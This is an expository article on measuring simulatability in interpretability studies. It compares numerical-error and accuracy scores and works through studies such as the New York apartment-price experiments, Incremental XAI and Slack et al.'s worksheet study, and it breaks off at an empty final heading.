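# Measuring whether people can predict a model's output: numerical error and answer accuracy in interpretability studies

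## What it means to predict a model's output

Simulatability is the degree to which a person can predict a machine-learning model's output for a given input. A model is a program that turns an input, such as the description of an apartment, into an output, such as a price, using numbers (its parameters) that a training procedure has fitted to past examples. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how people can understand such programs, use simulatability as a test of understanding. They can't observe understanding directly, so they record whether a person's prediction matches the model's output or how far off it is.

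### Running the model by hand

The strictest version of the idea comes from Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Lipton suggested that someone who fully understands a model should be able to take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation behind the output in "reasonable" time. Lipton conceded that "reasonable" is subjective, though the limits of human cognition probably keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. A model can fail this test because it is too large or because a single output takes too many steps to compute. A large model may still need few steps for each output. For example, a decision tree, which is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, may have thousands of branches while any one input passes through only a dozen of them. Lipton also concluded that no family of models is inherently simulatable in this sense. With enough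 inputs, a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested this definition almost literally. They asked 1,000 people from an online panel to run a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear model whose total is converted to a yes or no) or a small neural network. For the regression and the network, participants filled in a worksheet, where they multiplied each input by the printed weight, added up the column, put the total through a formula, and marked "Yes" if the result exceeded 0.5. As the number of operations rose, people took longer and made more mistakes, and with the largest networks they reached the limit of what they could do. The number of operations depends on the input as well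 as the model, and in one example tree it is 17 for one input and 32 for another.

Slack and colleagues had in mind a defence lawyer checking the arithmetic behind a client's risk score, which is a real but narrow need. The inputs on the worksheets had names like *a* and *b* and came from synthetic data, so a careful participant could get every answer right without knowing what the model was about.

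### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Hand calculation is also impractical for most models now in use, since a language model can have billions of parameters. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed two tasks that do not require participants to see the parameters. They considered these tasks a cheaper way to evaluate explanations than watching experts use a system in their real work, and a more informative one than a formula that involves no people.

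In forward simulation, the participant sees an input, usually with some explanation, and predicts the model's output for it. Doshi-Velez and Kim specified that the participant does this "regardless of the true output". This condition matters when the model is wrong, because if the model mistakes a sparrow for a finch, the participant's correct answer is "finch".

In counterfactual simulation, participants see an input and the model's output, then answer a question about a changed input. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version, participants had to say what must change for the model to produce a different, desired output. They also allowed for "related variants", one of which has largely replaced the original. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) showed people an input that had already been edited and asked what the model would now output, because this scales better than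 collecting creative edits from participants. Slack and colleagues had used a similar task a year earlier, which they called "what if" explainability. After the worksheet, their participants saw the same input with one number changed and gave a new answer, without blank boxes for redoing the sums.

Let f be the model, x the original input and x′ the changed one. In forward simulation, the participant predicts f(x). In the newer counterfactual task, the participant sees x, f(x) and x′ and predicts f(x′). In the 2017 wording, the participant finds an x′ for which f(x′) takes the desired value. This last task has many correct answers, and the participant chooses among them, so someone who has learned one effective change (for example, that adding a bathroom always raises the price) could use it on every trial and do well. An experimenter who chooses the changes can test the features that this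 person never understood.

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) still uses the older form. Participants moved a slider to change one attribute of a wine or a mushroom so that the model's classification would flip. In the main study, with 340 participants, accuracy was lower on this task than on forward simulation, which the paper attributes to the need to reason backwards. The newer form may also be harder than forward simulation, though the evidence is weaker. Before seeing any explanations, Hase and Bansal's participants scored 69.7% on forward trials and 63.1% on counterfactual ones, with margins of error of six to eight percentage points.

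### What the model gives and what the participant sees

Outputs come in several forms, and each allows a different kind of miss. A price is a number, so a guess can be close. A class is a label, so a guess matches or it does not. In the bird-recognition study in *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a trial succeeds when the participant's class is the same as the model's, and a person who identifies the bird correctly still fails if the model got it wrong. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, used a probability: how likely a language model is to answer "Yes" to a question about, for instance, a moral dilemma. A guess at a probability can be near or far, like a guess at a price. (The guesser there was GPT-4, an LLM simulator, which is a language model that takes the participant's place.)

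No reader can predict the exact wording of free text such as a summary. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore checked for pieces of information instead. For example, if a model explains that its news summaries include the key event, a reader should expect its summary of an article on the 2024 Olympics to mention the opening ceremony. Annotators then looked for such items in the actual text. Because they could see the text, the result measures what a reader ought to expect from the explanation, rather than what a reader predicted before seeing the output.

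The participant's side of the screen varies just as much. In some studies people see the model's own arithmetic, as on the worksheets of Slack and colleagues. Hase and Bansal covered much of the remaining range in one experiment on film reviews and income records:

- Feature weights. A method called LIME fits a small linear model to the large model's behaviour around one input and lists the features that count most, with a weight for each.
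- Rules. A method called Anchor looks for conditions, such as the presence of certain words, under which the output almost always stays the same.
- Similar examples. The participant sees the known case that the model treats as most like the new one.
- A path of edits. Small changes lead step by step from the input to one that receives a different output.

For language models, the explanation is usually a written rationale. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used both step-by-step reasoning and justifications that the model wrote after answering.

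The arithmetic is the model itself, whereas weights, rules and rationales are accounts of the model, and Lipton warned that accounts made after the fact can be plausible and misleading. A participant who believes a wrong account will predict badly, and the score will then reflect the explanation as much as the model. Some researchers use "simulatability" to describe the explanation itself. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the degree to which explanations help someone predict the outputs. Under that definition, a model so simple that anybody can predict it unaided scores nothing, although it would be highly transparent under Lipton's. To avoid this confusion, the improvement can be called explanation gain, which is the difference in score between predicting with an explanation (or after studying one) and predicting without one.

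### Three distances in one apartment

It is easy to measure the wrong thing even when a model's output is just a number. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) distinguished three quantities in an experiment with a model that predicted New York apartment prices. For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, and then estimated the selling price themselves.

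Suppose the model predicts that an apartment will sell for $1.0m. The participant guesses that the model's prediction will be $0.9m, but personally values the apartment at $1.2m. The apartment sold for $1.1m.

| Quantity | Distance between | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation error | the model's price ($1.0m) and the participant's guess of it ($0.9m) | $0.1m |
| Deviation from the model | the model's price ($1.0m) and the participant's own valuation ($1.2m) | $0.2m |
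| Prediction error | the sale price ($1.1m) and the participant's own valuation ($1.2m) | $0.1m |

The model's price is m, the participant's guess of that price is uₘ, the participant's own valuation is uₐ, and the actual sale price is a. Simulation error is |m − uₘ|, the participant's deviation from the model is |m − uₐ|, and prediction error is |a − uₐ|. Only simulation error measures simulatability. It equals the prediction error in this example by coincidence.

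Deviation from the model is the measure people most easily mistake for simulation error, since both compare a participant's figure with the model's. But for deviation, the participant gives that figure after seeing the model's price. Someone who guessed that the model's price would be $1.4m, then saw that it was $1.0m and adopted it, would have a deviation of zero and a simulation error of $0.4m. That person relies on the model without being able to predict it. An estate agent who ignored the model might have a prediction error near zero, having estimated the actual price well, and still guess the model's price badly.

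### The parts of a study

Every simulation study needs training cases, test cases, a response format, a comparison, and a score. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study simple enough to illustrate each of these. Its 200 participants looked at jagged curves and predicted whether an AI would assign each one to Class A or Class B. A coloured overlay marked the part of the curve that determined the class, where a peak meant A and a valley meant B. The experimenters used no real AI and generated the curves and classifications together, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation looked like.

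Participants first predicted the AI's output for 20 training curves, and after each prediction they learned what the AI had "decided". Without such training, people can rely only on their own expectations. Participants then made predictions for 20 more curves without feedback. The apartment experiments used ten apartments for training and twelve for the test.

The response format here was a choice of two classes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a price scale in steps of $100,000. Hong and Roth asked for a yes or no, a confidence rating and a short justification. They told participants to predict the "robot's" answer rather than state their own belief. This instruction is useful because people who read a question tend to answer it themselves.

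What a score can show depends on the comparison condition. Baer and colleagues divided people among four versions of the overlay, which covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the true stretch. This lets them compare better explanations with worse ones, but without a no-overlay group they cannot tell whether any overlay is better than none. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a design that can test this, in which the same prediction is made once without the explanation and once with it. The apartment experiments included a group who saw no model. They had nothing to simulate, so they serve as a baseline only for prediction error.

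The score was simulation accuracy, the share of the 20 test trials in which the participant named the class the AI chose. Half the curves belonged to each class, so random guessing would score 0.50 on average. Average accuracy was 0.69 with the fully correct overlay and 0.525 with the worst one. Few participants with the fully correct overlay scored near their group's average, since some scored very high and others stayed near chance.

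### Which score shows understanding

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues took a small simulation error as a sign that people understand the model well. Hase and Bansal also held that someone who can predict a model understands why it produces its outputs. Philosophers have long doubted this inference. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) likens simulation to the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but produces sensible replies in it by following a rule book. The worksheets of Slack and colleagues fit that description rather well. Mills and colleagues give the extreme case of an "explanation" that is a copy of the model's weights, which would permit "perfect simulation but minimal model comprehension". They still built their benchmark on simulatability, reasoning that a faithful and complete explanation must at least allow prediction,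 which makes a failure to predict more informative than a success.

Baer and colleagues found that people can predict a model's output without correctly naming the pattern it uses. Of the 51 people with fully correct overlays, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves. A random guesser would do that about six times in a thousand, so luck does not explain the result. When asked what pattern the AI used, only 12 of the 23 named the right one, while nine named a wrong one and two reported none. The other eleven may have learned to read the overlay without grasping the rule, or they may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words. A single open question cannot distinguish these explanations. Baer and colleagues treat prediction as one of several abilities that make up understanding.

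How well people predict a model's output also depends on the task. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of systems that make recommendations to groups, people did best at spotting errors and found counterfactual questions hard. Part of this difference comes from the format, because the error questions had two possible answers and the others had four or more. Counterfactual questions also took about twice as long to answer as plain predictions.

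Researchers who agree on prediction as the test still have to decide how to measure it, and *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that no specific protocol exists. One measure is the absolute difference between a person's estimate and the model's output, and another is the rate of correct answers to multiple-choice questions. The participant who guessed $0.9m when the model's price was $1.0m is off by $0.1m on the first measure. On a multiple-choice question, the same guess is correct if the options are "below $1.5m" and "above $1.5m", but wrong if they go up in steps of $100,000.

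## Measuring how far a guess is from the output

When a model outputs a number, simulation error measures how far a person's guess is from that number. If the model prices an apartment at $1.0m, an experimenter who recorded only exact matches would count guesses of $0.9m and $2.0m as equally wrong, although the first is much closer.

Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, chose absolute error because their model predicts a price rather than a class. They reported their results as raw dollar differences, which they thought sufficient to show whether an effect matters in practice. Using dollars also helps researchers choose a sample size, because they can decide in advance what difference matters, which would be hard on a scale without units. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited enough people for their first apartment experiment to detect a $50,000 difference between two conditions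 in deviation from the model.

### One model shown in four ways

That experiment had 1,250 participants, all in the United States, who each earned a flat $2.50 through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. A control group of 252 saw no model. The other 998 saw a linear model that priced apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side, and were randomly assigned to one of four presentations of it. The model used either two features (bathrooms and square footage) or eight (adding bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school), and its weights were either visible or hidden. People in the hidden conditions could still see which features the model used.

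The two-feature model with visible weights computes an apartment's price as $350,000 per bathroom, plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000. An apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet comes to $350,000 + $925,000 − $260,000 = $1,015,000, which participants saw as $1.0m.

If the two models had given different prices, one set might have been easier to guess. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore gave the eight-feature model the same constant and weights for bathrooms and square footage as the two-feature model, and fitted only the other six weights. Then they picked apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions agreed. Participants saw all eight facts about each apartment, whichever model they had. With these controls, any difference between conditions must come from the presentation.

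For each of the ten training apartments, participants saw the model's price, estimated the sale price and then learned the actual price. In the test, they first guessed the model's price by setting a slider between zero and $3m. Participants who were shown the model's weights could still see them while guessing. The last two of the twelve test apartments had odd layouts and served a different purpose, so the simulation results come from the first ten.

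### Ten answers from one person

The 998 participants who saw a model made almost 10,000 guesses about those ten apartments, but the guesses are not independent, because someone who thinks the model overprices everything will repeatedly guess too high. Treating each guess as if it came from a different person would make the results look more certain than they are.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a mixed-effects model, a standard method for repeated answers. In its simplest form, it splits each error into three parts:

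eᵢⱼ = μ + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here eᵢⱼ is participant i's error on apartment j, μ is the average error in that participant's condition, bᵢ is how much worse or better this person tends to do than that average, and εᵢⱼ is the remainder. The method is called "mixed" because it treats μ as a fixed quantity to estimate and the bᵢ as random draws from a population of people.

The correction can be large. If stable differences between people accounted for half the variation in errors, ten answers from one person would give about as much information as 1.8 answers from separate people. The published tests have 994 degrees of freedom, the number of participants minus the number of conditions, so their sample size is the number of people, not the number of guesses.

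Everyone saw the same ten apartments, so the gaps between groups can't come from one group getting harder apartments. But the gaps could have been larger or smaller with a different ten, and a mixed-effects model of this kind does not make these ten representative of all apartments.

### Two visible weights help and eight may not

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and divided the prices by ten, to match typical American prices. They wanted to know whether people had struggled only because New York is so expensive. The mean simulation errors were:

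| Presentation of the model | New York prices | Prices divided by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | $132,000 | $12,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $20,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $22,000 |
| Eight features, weights visible | $261,000 | $26,000 |

The researchers had preregistered the prediction that the visible two-feature model would be easiest to simulate, and it was. Its advantage over the other three conditions was about twelve times the standard error in the first experiment and ten times in the second, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

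The visible eight-feature model had the largest error in both experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared it with the other three conditions together and found a clear difference in both experiments (t = 7.96 and t = 7.23). They had not planned this comparison and made it only after a later experiment suggested that visible weights might overload people. However, the other three conditions include the visible two-feature model, which was so easy to predict that almost any condition would have a larger error.

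Comparing the two eight-feature conditions, where the gap is $22,000, is a fairer test of whether visible weights do harm. The published means and test statistics imply that this gap is roughly two standard errors in the first experiment and three in the second. This is decent evidence, especially since the pattern appeared twice, but it is much weaker than the evidence that showing two weights helps. The result may also be partly due to this particular model, which had a negative weight on the total number of rooms to offset the weights on bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that participants found the negative weight confusing or thought it was a mistake.

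Even $132,000 is a surprisingly large error for people who could see the formula. Anyone who did the calculation would have been almost exactly right, so many participants evidently did not do it. They had no financial reason to, because they were paid the same for good and bad guesses. The score therefore depends on people's effort as well as their understanding.

Taking the absolute value also discards the direction of an error. One of the odd apartments had three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model priced it at about $1.5m because it gave bathrooms a large weight. Participants who could not see the weights guessed too low, apparently because they wrongly assumed the model would take the strange layout into account. An average of signed errors (guess minus output) would reveal a shared misconception like this, but simulation error would be the same if everyone had guessed too high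 by the same amount.

### What to compare an error with

A guess at a price has no natural chance level like the 50% of a two-way choice. Someone who set the slider at random between zero and $3m would have missed the ten model prices by about $855,000 on average. If the slider had run to $5m, the average error would have been about $1.6m. People don't guess this way, so neither number is a very useful baseline.

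A constant guess is a better baseline. The model's ten test prices ranged from $0.6m to $2.0m, and the best constant guess would have missed them by an average of $390,000, but choosing it requires knowing the test prices in advance. A participant who always answered $850,000, the median of the model's prices in training, would have missed by an average of $490,000. All four groups had smaller average errors than either constant guess, so people in every condition had learned something that helped them tell the model's high prices from its low ones.

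Dividing the error by that of the best constant guess also removes most of the dependence on price scale. With New York prices, the visible two-feature group's error was 34% of this baseline error, and the visible eight-feature group's was 67%. In the second experiment, which divided the prices by ten, the figures were 31% and 67%. Participants did about equally well in both experiments, although the dollar errors make the second look ten times easier.

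Another way to remove the scale is to divide each error by the model's price for that apartment. The resulting percentage error gives more weight to misses on cheap apartments, because a $100,000 miss is 17% of a $0.6m apartment but only 5% of a $2.0m one. That may be right if the question is whether people can price ordinary homes, but the researcher should choose percentage error for that reason and not merely to remove the scale.

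Prior knowledge is a harder problem. The model explained 82% of the variance in sale prices, so anyone who knows the market already knows a good deal about its output. A participant who ignored the model and named each apartment's true sale price would have had an average simulation error of about $180,000, which is lower than the error in three of the four groups. No participant was that well informed, and the group without a model missed the sale prices by $331,000 on average. But an estate agent could get a fairly low simulation error without having learned anything about the model.

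Random assignment solves this problem for comparisons within an experiment because it spreads people who know house prices roughly evenly across the conditions. Differences in that knowledge are therefore unlikely to explain the $74,000 gap between visible and hidden weights in the two-feature conditions. But random assignment doesn't show how much market knowledge contributed to the remaining $132,000 error, or how much it helped people avoid a larger one. It also doesn't help with comparisons between studies that recruited different kinds of people.

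The control group could supply the missing baseline. These people valued the same ten apartments without seeing the model, so the distance between their valuations and the model's prices would show how closely people can guess those prices from market knowledge alone. The data needed to calculate this are public. The other participants' own valuations would be a worse baseline, because seeing the model changes those valuations. In a pilot for a later experiment, people shown the visible two-feature model gave valuations closer to the model's price even before they saw that price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that these people had learned the model's weights and started pricing apartments the same way.

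### Guessing with the explanation in view and without it

In the apartment experiments, the visible weights were the model itself. Bo and colleagues wanted a harder case. They decided against reusing the New York data because, to their surprise, a single linear model already predicted those prices very well. Instead, they took 21,613 house sales from King County in the state of Washington and trained a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. As nobody can work through a random forest by hand, participants saw a linear approximation of it called the AI Explainer, with weights for bathrooms, living area, building grade and age. Each participant had one of four versions:

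- *Global*: one set of weights for all houses.
- *Subglobal*: one set for houses under 2,500 square feet and a separate set for larger ones.
- *Incremental*: a base set for the smaller houses, plus adjustments for the larger ones. The training procedure pushed the adjustments towards zero, so that people would have fewer numbers to remember.
- *Local*: different weights for each house, fitted with LIME to similar houses.

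All 160 participants had passed a screening test on how to read the weights, which another 336 people failed, so the results describe people who are better with tables of numbers than most. Participants took a median of 96 minutes to finish the study, and each saw 30 houses from a pool of 100, half of them large.

For each house, participants first saw only its features and guessed both the Explainer's estimate and the random forest's price. They could type in the weights they remembered and have the interface calculate the result, so arithmetic was less of an obstacle than in the apartment experiments. They then saw the true weights and the Explainer's estimate, and guessed the random forest's price again before seeing the correct answer. Bo and colleagues call the error before participants saw the explanation a measure of "sustained understanding" and the error while they could see it a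 measure of "supported understanding". After the last house, participants typed out the weights from memory.

The mean errors, grouped as Bo and colleagues reported them, were:

| What participants guessed | Versions with smaller errors | Versions with larger errors |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest's price, explanation in view | Subglobal, incremental, local: $66,000 | Global: $145,100 |
| Random forest's price, explanation not in view | Subglobal, incremental, local: $172,600 | Global: $270,100 |
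| Explainer's estimate, explanation not in view | Subglobal, incremental: $134,200 | Global, local: $231,600 |

Removing the explanation increased the error by more than $100,000 in each group of versions. People could evidently use information on the screen that they had not learned well enough to apply later. The two measures therefore need to be separate, and the apartment results for visible weights belong with the "supported" kind.

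The local version illustrates the difference. It was among the best while people could see it, but its weights changed from house to house and left them with little to remember. On large houses, with the explanation out of view, people who had trained on the subglobal or incremental version were $104,600 closer to the random forest's price than those who had trained on the local one. (The paper prints the same $104,600 as the mean error of the better group, which looks like a slip, so only the difference is usable.)

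Participants remembered the weights about equally well in all versions, except for the constant that the Explainer adds at the end. The incremental group recalled it $456,000 more accurately than the global and local groups. The constant was between about −$0.7m and −$1.7m, and an error in recalling it is not comparable to an error in a house price, even though both are in dollars.

When participants can see the explanation, their error can be compared with what they would get by copying the Explainer's estimate. Bo and colleagues measured how far each version of the Explainer was from the random forest, without any participants. For an equal mix of small and large houses, their figures give errors of roughly $81,000 for the global version, $60,000 for the subglobal, $65,000 for the incremental and $37,000 for the local. These come from a larger set of houses than the participants saw, so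 the comparison is rough. Still, the global group's error of $145,100 is far larger than copying would have given, and the other groups' error of $66,000 is a little larger than the $54,000 they would have averaged by copying. Participants seem to have adjusted the displayed estimate and usually made it worse. Part of the better versions' advantage is that they displayed a more accurate estimate. I expect guesses made without the explanation to be a better measure of what people had learned.

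Bo and colleagues describe the global group's disadvantage without the explanation as a 16.5% difference in error, which is the dollar difference divided by the average house price of $589,800. Relative to the global group's own error, the other groups' errors were 36% smaller. Both figures are valid, but a reader who sees only "16.5% lower error" will probably assume it is relative to the global group's error.

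The analysis again used a mixed-effects model. Participants saw different random selections of houses, so one person could get a harder set than another. Bo and colleagues therefore included terms for the house and its place in the sequence, as well as for the participant. Like Baer and colleagues, they had no group without an explanation, so the study can only rank the four versions against each other.

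### Wild guesses

A few very bad guesses can change an average a lot. If the model's price is $0.6m and a participant drags the slider to $3m, the error is $2.4m. This adds $240,000 to that person's average over ten apartments, which is more than the gap between the best and worst conditions. In a group of 250 people, it moves the group's mean by only about $1,000. In a group of 40, about the size of those in the King County study, it would move the mean by $6,000. Random assignment makes such people equally likely to land in any group, so they mostly add noise. It helps less if one of the explanations confuses people, but then their wild guesses are part of the result.

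The ends of the slider limit how large an error can be, but they also give participants information about the price. A participant with no idea of the price can see that the maximum is $3m and guess somewhere in the middle. Bo and colleagues gave everyone the same wide range to avoid hinting at the answer. This keeps the comparison between groups fair, but the size of the errors still depends on where the slider ends.

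Researchers usually handle extreme values by reporting the median error. If nine guesses miss by $50,000 and one misses by $2m, the mean error is $245,000 and the median is $50,000. The median describes the typical guess better, but it ignores the $2m miss, and the main reason to measure distance is to capture the size of mistakes. Studies can easily report both the mean and the median.

*Transferable XAI* (2026) extends the incremental method to predictions of health risks and air pollution. Because the errors had a long tail, the study analyzes their logarithms. On a log scale, halving an error counts the same whether it falls from 100 to 50 or from 10 to 5, so the largest errors have much less influence. However, differences between errors become ratios instead of amounts, and an exactly correct guess needs special treatment because zero has no logarithm. For weights that people recalled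 from memory, the study uses percentage error, since errors are larger for larger weights. Percentage error works badly for a weight near zero, where a trivial slip can be an error of 1,000%.

*Transferable XAI* also differs from the earlier studies in that its main simulation score measures how far a participant's guess is from the Explainer's output, rather than from the output of the AI system the Explainer approximates. A low error therefore shows only that people have learned the explanation.

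Researchers can also delete extreme answers. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) did this in a study of 236 people, who worked with a random forest that priced Dutch houses from ten features. Participants got no explanation, a list of how much each feature had contributed to the price, or one of two kinds of counterfactual. A point counterfactual gave a specific set of changes that would lower the model's price by 50,000, and an interval counterfactual gave ranges of values that would do so. For the first 20 houses, participants saw the AI's price and their explanation, if they had one. For the next 20, they saw only the house, and guessed both the true price and the AI's price before getting feedback.

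Röber and colleagues removed any guess that fell outside the middle half of all guesses by more than one and a half times the width of that half. This rule is based on the guess rather than its error, so if they applied it across all houses together, it could remove an accurate guess about a very expensive house and keep a terrible guess that was an ordinary price. A rule based on the error would avoid that problem, but it would also remove evidence that people sometimes misjudge the model badly.

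The paper found no significant difference between the groups in how well people guessed the AI's price, but it concludes that interval counterfactuals improve "model understanding". It bases this conclusion on the first 20 houses, where people could see the AI's price and those with interval counterfactuals came closer to the *true* price than those without an explanation. In the terms used here, this is prediction error. It may show that the explanation helped people use the AI's price sensibly, but it is not evidence that they could predict the AI.

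The null result does not prove that the explanations had no effect on simulation. Röber and colleagues rescaled the errors to standard deviations before the analysis, so readers cannot tell from the coefficients whether the study could have missed a difference of €5,000 or one of €50,000. Bo and colleagues may have found differences between explanations where this study did not because their participants had passed a test, spent about four times as long on the task and could practise with weights that apply to many houses. A list of changes that would make one house cheaper is much less useful for pricing the next one.

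## Counting correct answers

Simulation error needs an output that lies on a scale. For models that output a class instead, such as "offensive" or "not offensive", the usual score is simulation accuracy. Feldhus, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *INTERROLANG*, tested a chat interface that explains text classifiers. In slightly tidied form, their definition is

simulation accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[gᵢ = mᵢ]

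where N is the number of trials, mᵢ is the model's output on trial i, gᵢ is the participant's guess, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The true class of the text doesn't appear in the formula.

The main advantage of accuracy is that its chance level is known. Someone who picks between two options at random will be right half the time on average, whether the question is about loans or mushrooms. In the apartment experiments, by contrast, the error of a random guess depended on the slider's range. Accuracies on different subjects are therefore comparable as long as the questions have the same number of options, whereas a $132,000 error on an apartment has no sensible comparison with an error in predicted air pollution. Accuracy is also easy to explain to participants, who know what a right answer is but may not know whether being $100,000 off is good.

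Accuracy is harder to compare when the number of options varies. Feldhus and colleagues pooled three tasks, two with two possible classes and one with four. Participants saw three texts from each task, so random guessing would have scored about 42% overall. Accuracy was 95% for written rationales and 85% for counterfactuals, here edited versions of the text that change the model's label. These percentages appear to be 18 of 19 and 17 of 20 answers. They come from only six participants, four of whom co-wrote the paper, so they are weak evidence about which type of explanation is better.

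### From quizzes to controlled experiments

Researchers were counting correct answers well before "simulatability" became the usual word. Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) showed people examples of a system's behavior with different kinds of explanation, then tested how well they understood the system. In a study of credit scoring, *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) found that people were more accurate with decision tables than with the other formats. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) compared rule lists, in which each if-then rule applies only if all the earlier ones failed, with decision sets, in which each rule stands alone. People described the boundaries between classes faster and more accurately with decision sets.

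Each of these studies compared whole formats, so a designer could learn that tables work better than trees, but not which property of a table to keep. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used only decision sets and varied their properties one or two at a time.

They wrote the rules by hand, in the style of rules that a machine-learning system might produce. The rules described the food preferences of fictional aliens or, in a second version, the medicines that suited them. Nobody knows anything about aliens, so participants could not use outside knowledge, and every question concerned a new alien. A typical rule was that if it is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or if the alien is calm, the system recommends dairy or vegetables. Participants answered three types of question:

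- Simulation: choose a recommendation that fits the rules.
- Verification: decide whether a given recommendation fits.
- Counterfactual: decide whether the verdict on a recommendation changes when one observation about the alien changes.

### When complexity costs time

Lage and colleagues ran six experiments with 150 people each. They varied the number of rules (two to ten), the length of each rule's output, how often the same condition appeared, and the number of new concepts (one to five). A new concept was a combination of conditions that recurred in the rules, either under its own name or spelled out each time.

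New concepts slowed people down the most. Each one added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly in both the food and the medicine versions, so going from one to five added about 24 seconds. Each extra rule added about one second, but this effect was statistically clear only in the medicine version. (In the paper's text this is the food version, but the p-values indicate medicine.) Repeating conditions had no clear effect. People were also faster when the rules spelled a concept out than when they gave it a name, perhaps because they had to look up a named concept's definition on another line.

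None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. If Lage and colleagues had recorded only right and wrong answers, they would have had no evidence that five new concepts are harder to use than one.

They attribute the result to their instructions, which told participants to put accuracy before speed. Participants could spend longer on hard questions until they got them right. In pilot studies with a time limit, accuracy was much lower because people answered as time ran out rather than give no answer. Difficulty can therefore show up as errors or as slower answers, depending on what the experimenter asks for, and a study that measures only one may miss it.

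The choice of participants probably contributed too. Lage and colleagues analysed data from only 367 of the 900 people they recruited. They excluded nearly all the others for failing the practice questions, which filtered out many who were clicking through to get paid. Those who remained could already use the rules, so their accuracy had less room to vary.

Time alone is a poor measure, because someone who clicks at random is very fast. Lage and colleagues therefore included only the times of correct answers, and subtracted each person's average so that slow readers did not distort the comparison. They also dropped six people who took more than five minutes on a single question, assuming something had distracted them.

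In all six experiments, the odds of a right answer were lower on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions, by between 31% and 82%. However, the two question types have different chance levels. Counterfactual questions had two possible answers, each correct equally often, so chance was 50%. For simulation questions, participants ticked boxes and several combinations could be right, so there is no simple chance level. Lage and colleagues correctly argue that accuracy on simulation questions was too high to come from guessing, but the two scores are still on different scales.

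### A thousand people and two yes-or-no questions

Slack and colleagues gave every question two possible answers, which makes chance easy to work out. Each of their 1,000 participants saw all three kinds of model in random order and, for each one, answered about an original input and then about a changed version of it. The analysis covers the 930 people who solved a simple addition problem and said that they had really tried. (Participants knew they would get their $3.50 even if they admitted that they hadn't.)

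| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |
| Expected from random guessing | 465 (50%) | 465 (50%) | 232.5 (25%) |

The chance levels in the last row depend on how Slack and colleagues chose the inputs. For each trained model they picked eight pairs of an original and a changed input. The model's output was "yes" for half of the originals and half of the changed inputs, and it differed between the two in half of the pairs. So each possible pattern (yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no) occurred in exactly two of the eight pairs. A participant who always answers "yes" is right half the time on each question and a quarter of the time on both. A participant who picks the first answer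 at random and repeats it also has a 25% chance of getting both right.

An error in the survey software removed two of the eight pairs for decision trees on one of the four datasets, so the correct answers there may be split slightly unevenly between "yes" and "no". Even in the worst case, someone who always answered "yes" would have been right on about 54% of the tree questions, far below the 77% that participants achieved.

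To test whether people did better than chance, Slack and colleagues used an exact binomial test. It starts from the assumption that each of the 930 answers is a fair coin toss. The probability of exactly k correct answers is then

P(k) = C(930, k) / 2⁹³⁰

where C(930, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are the correct ones. The p-value is the total probability of all counts at least as far from 465 as the observed one. Coin tosses would give between about 435 and 495 correct answers 95% of the time, so 717 is wildly improbable, and so is 556. The test requires independent answers, and here that is reasonable because each person contributed only one answer to each count.

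The researchers considered 28 statistical tests. When someone runs many tests, a few are likely to look significant by chance, so they multiplied every p-value by 28 (the Bonferroni correction). Only one of the six single-question results loses significance after this correction. For the neural network's changed inputs, 499 correct answers give a p-value of about 0.03 before the correction and 0.78 after it. Slack and colleagues concluded that people can predict how trees and regressions respond to a small change, but found no such evidence for neural networks. The corrected confidence interval for the networks runs from 49% to 59%, which is consistent with both guessing and a modest ability to predict.

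The same 930 people answered questions about all three models, but the paper compares the counts of correct answers with Fisher's exact test, which treats the counts as coming from different people. The tree's lead over the other two models is so large that this hardly matters. On the original inputs, regression and the network differed by only 36 correct answers, and the test found no reliable difference. A test that compared each person's answers across models might have found one.

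### Removing the lucky guesses

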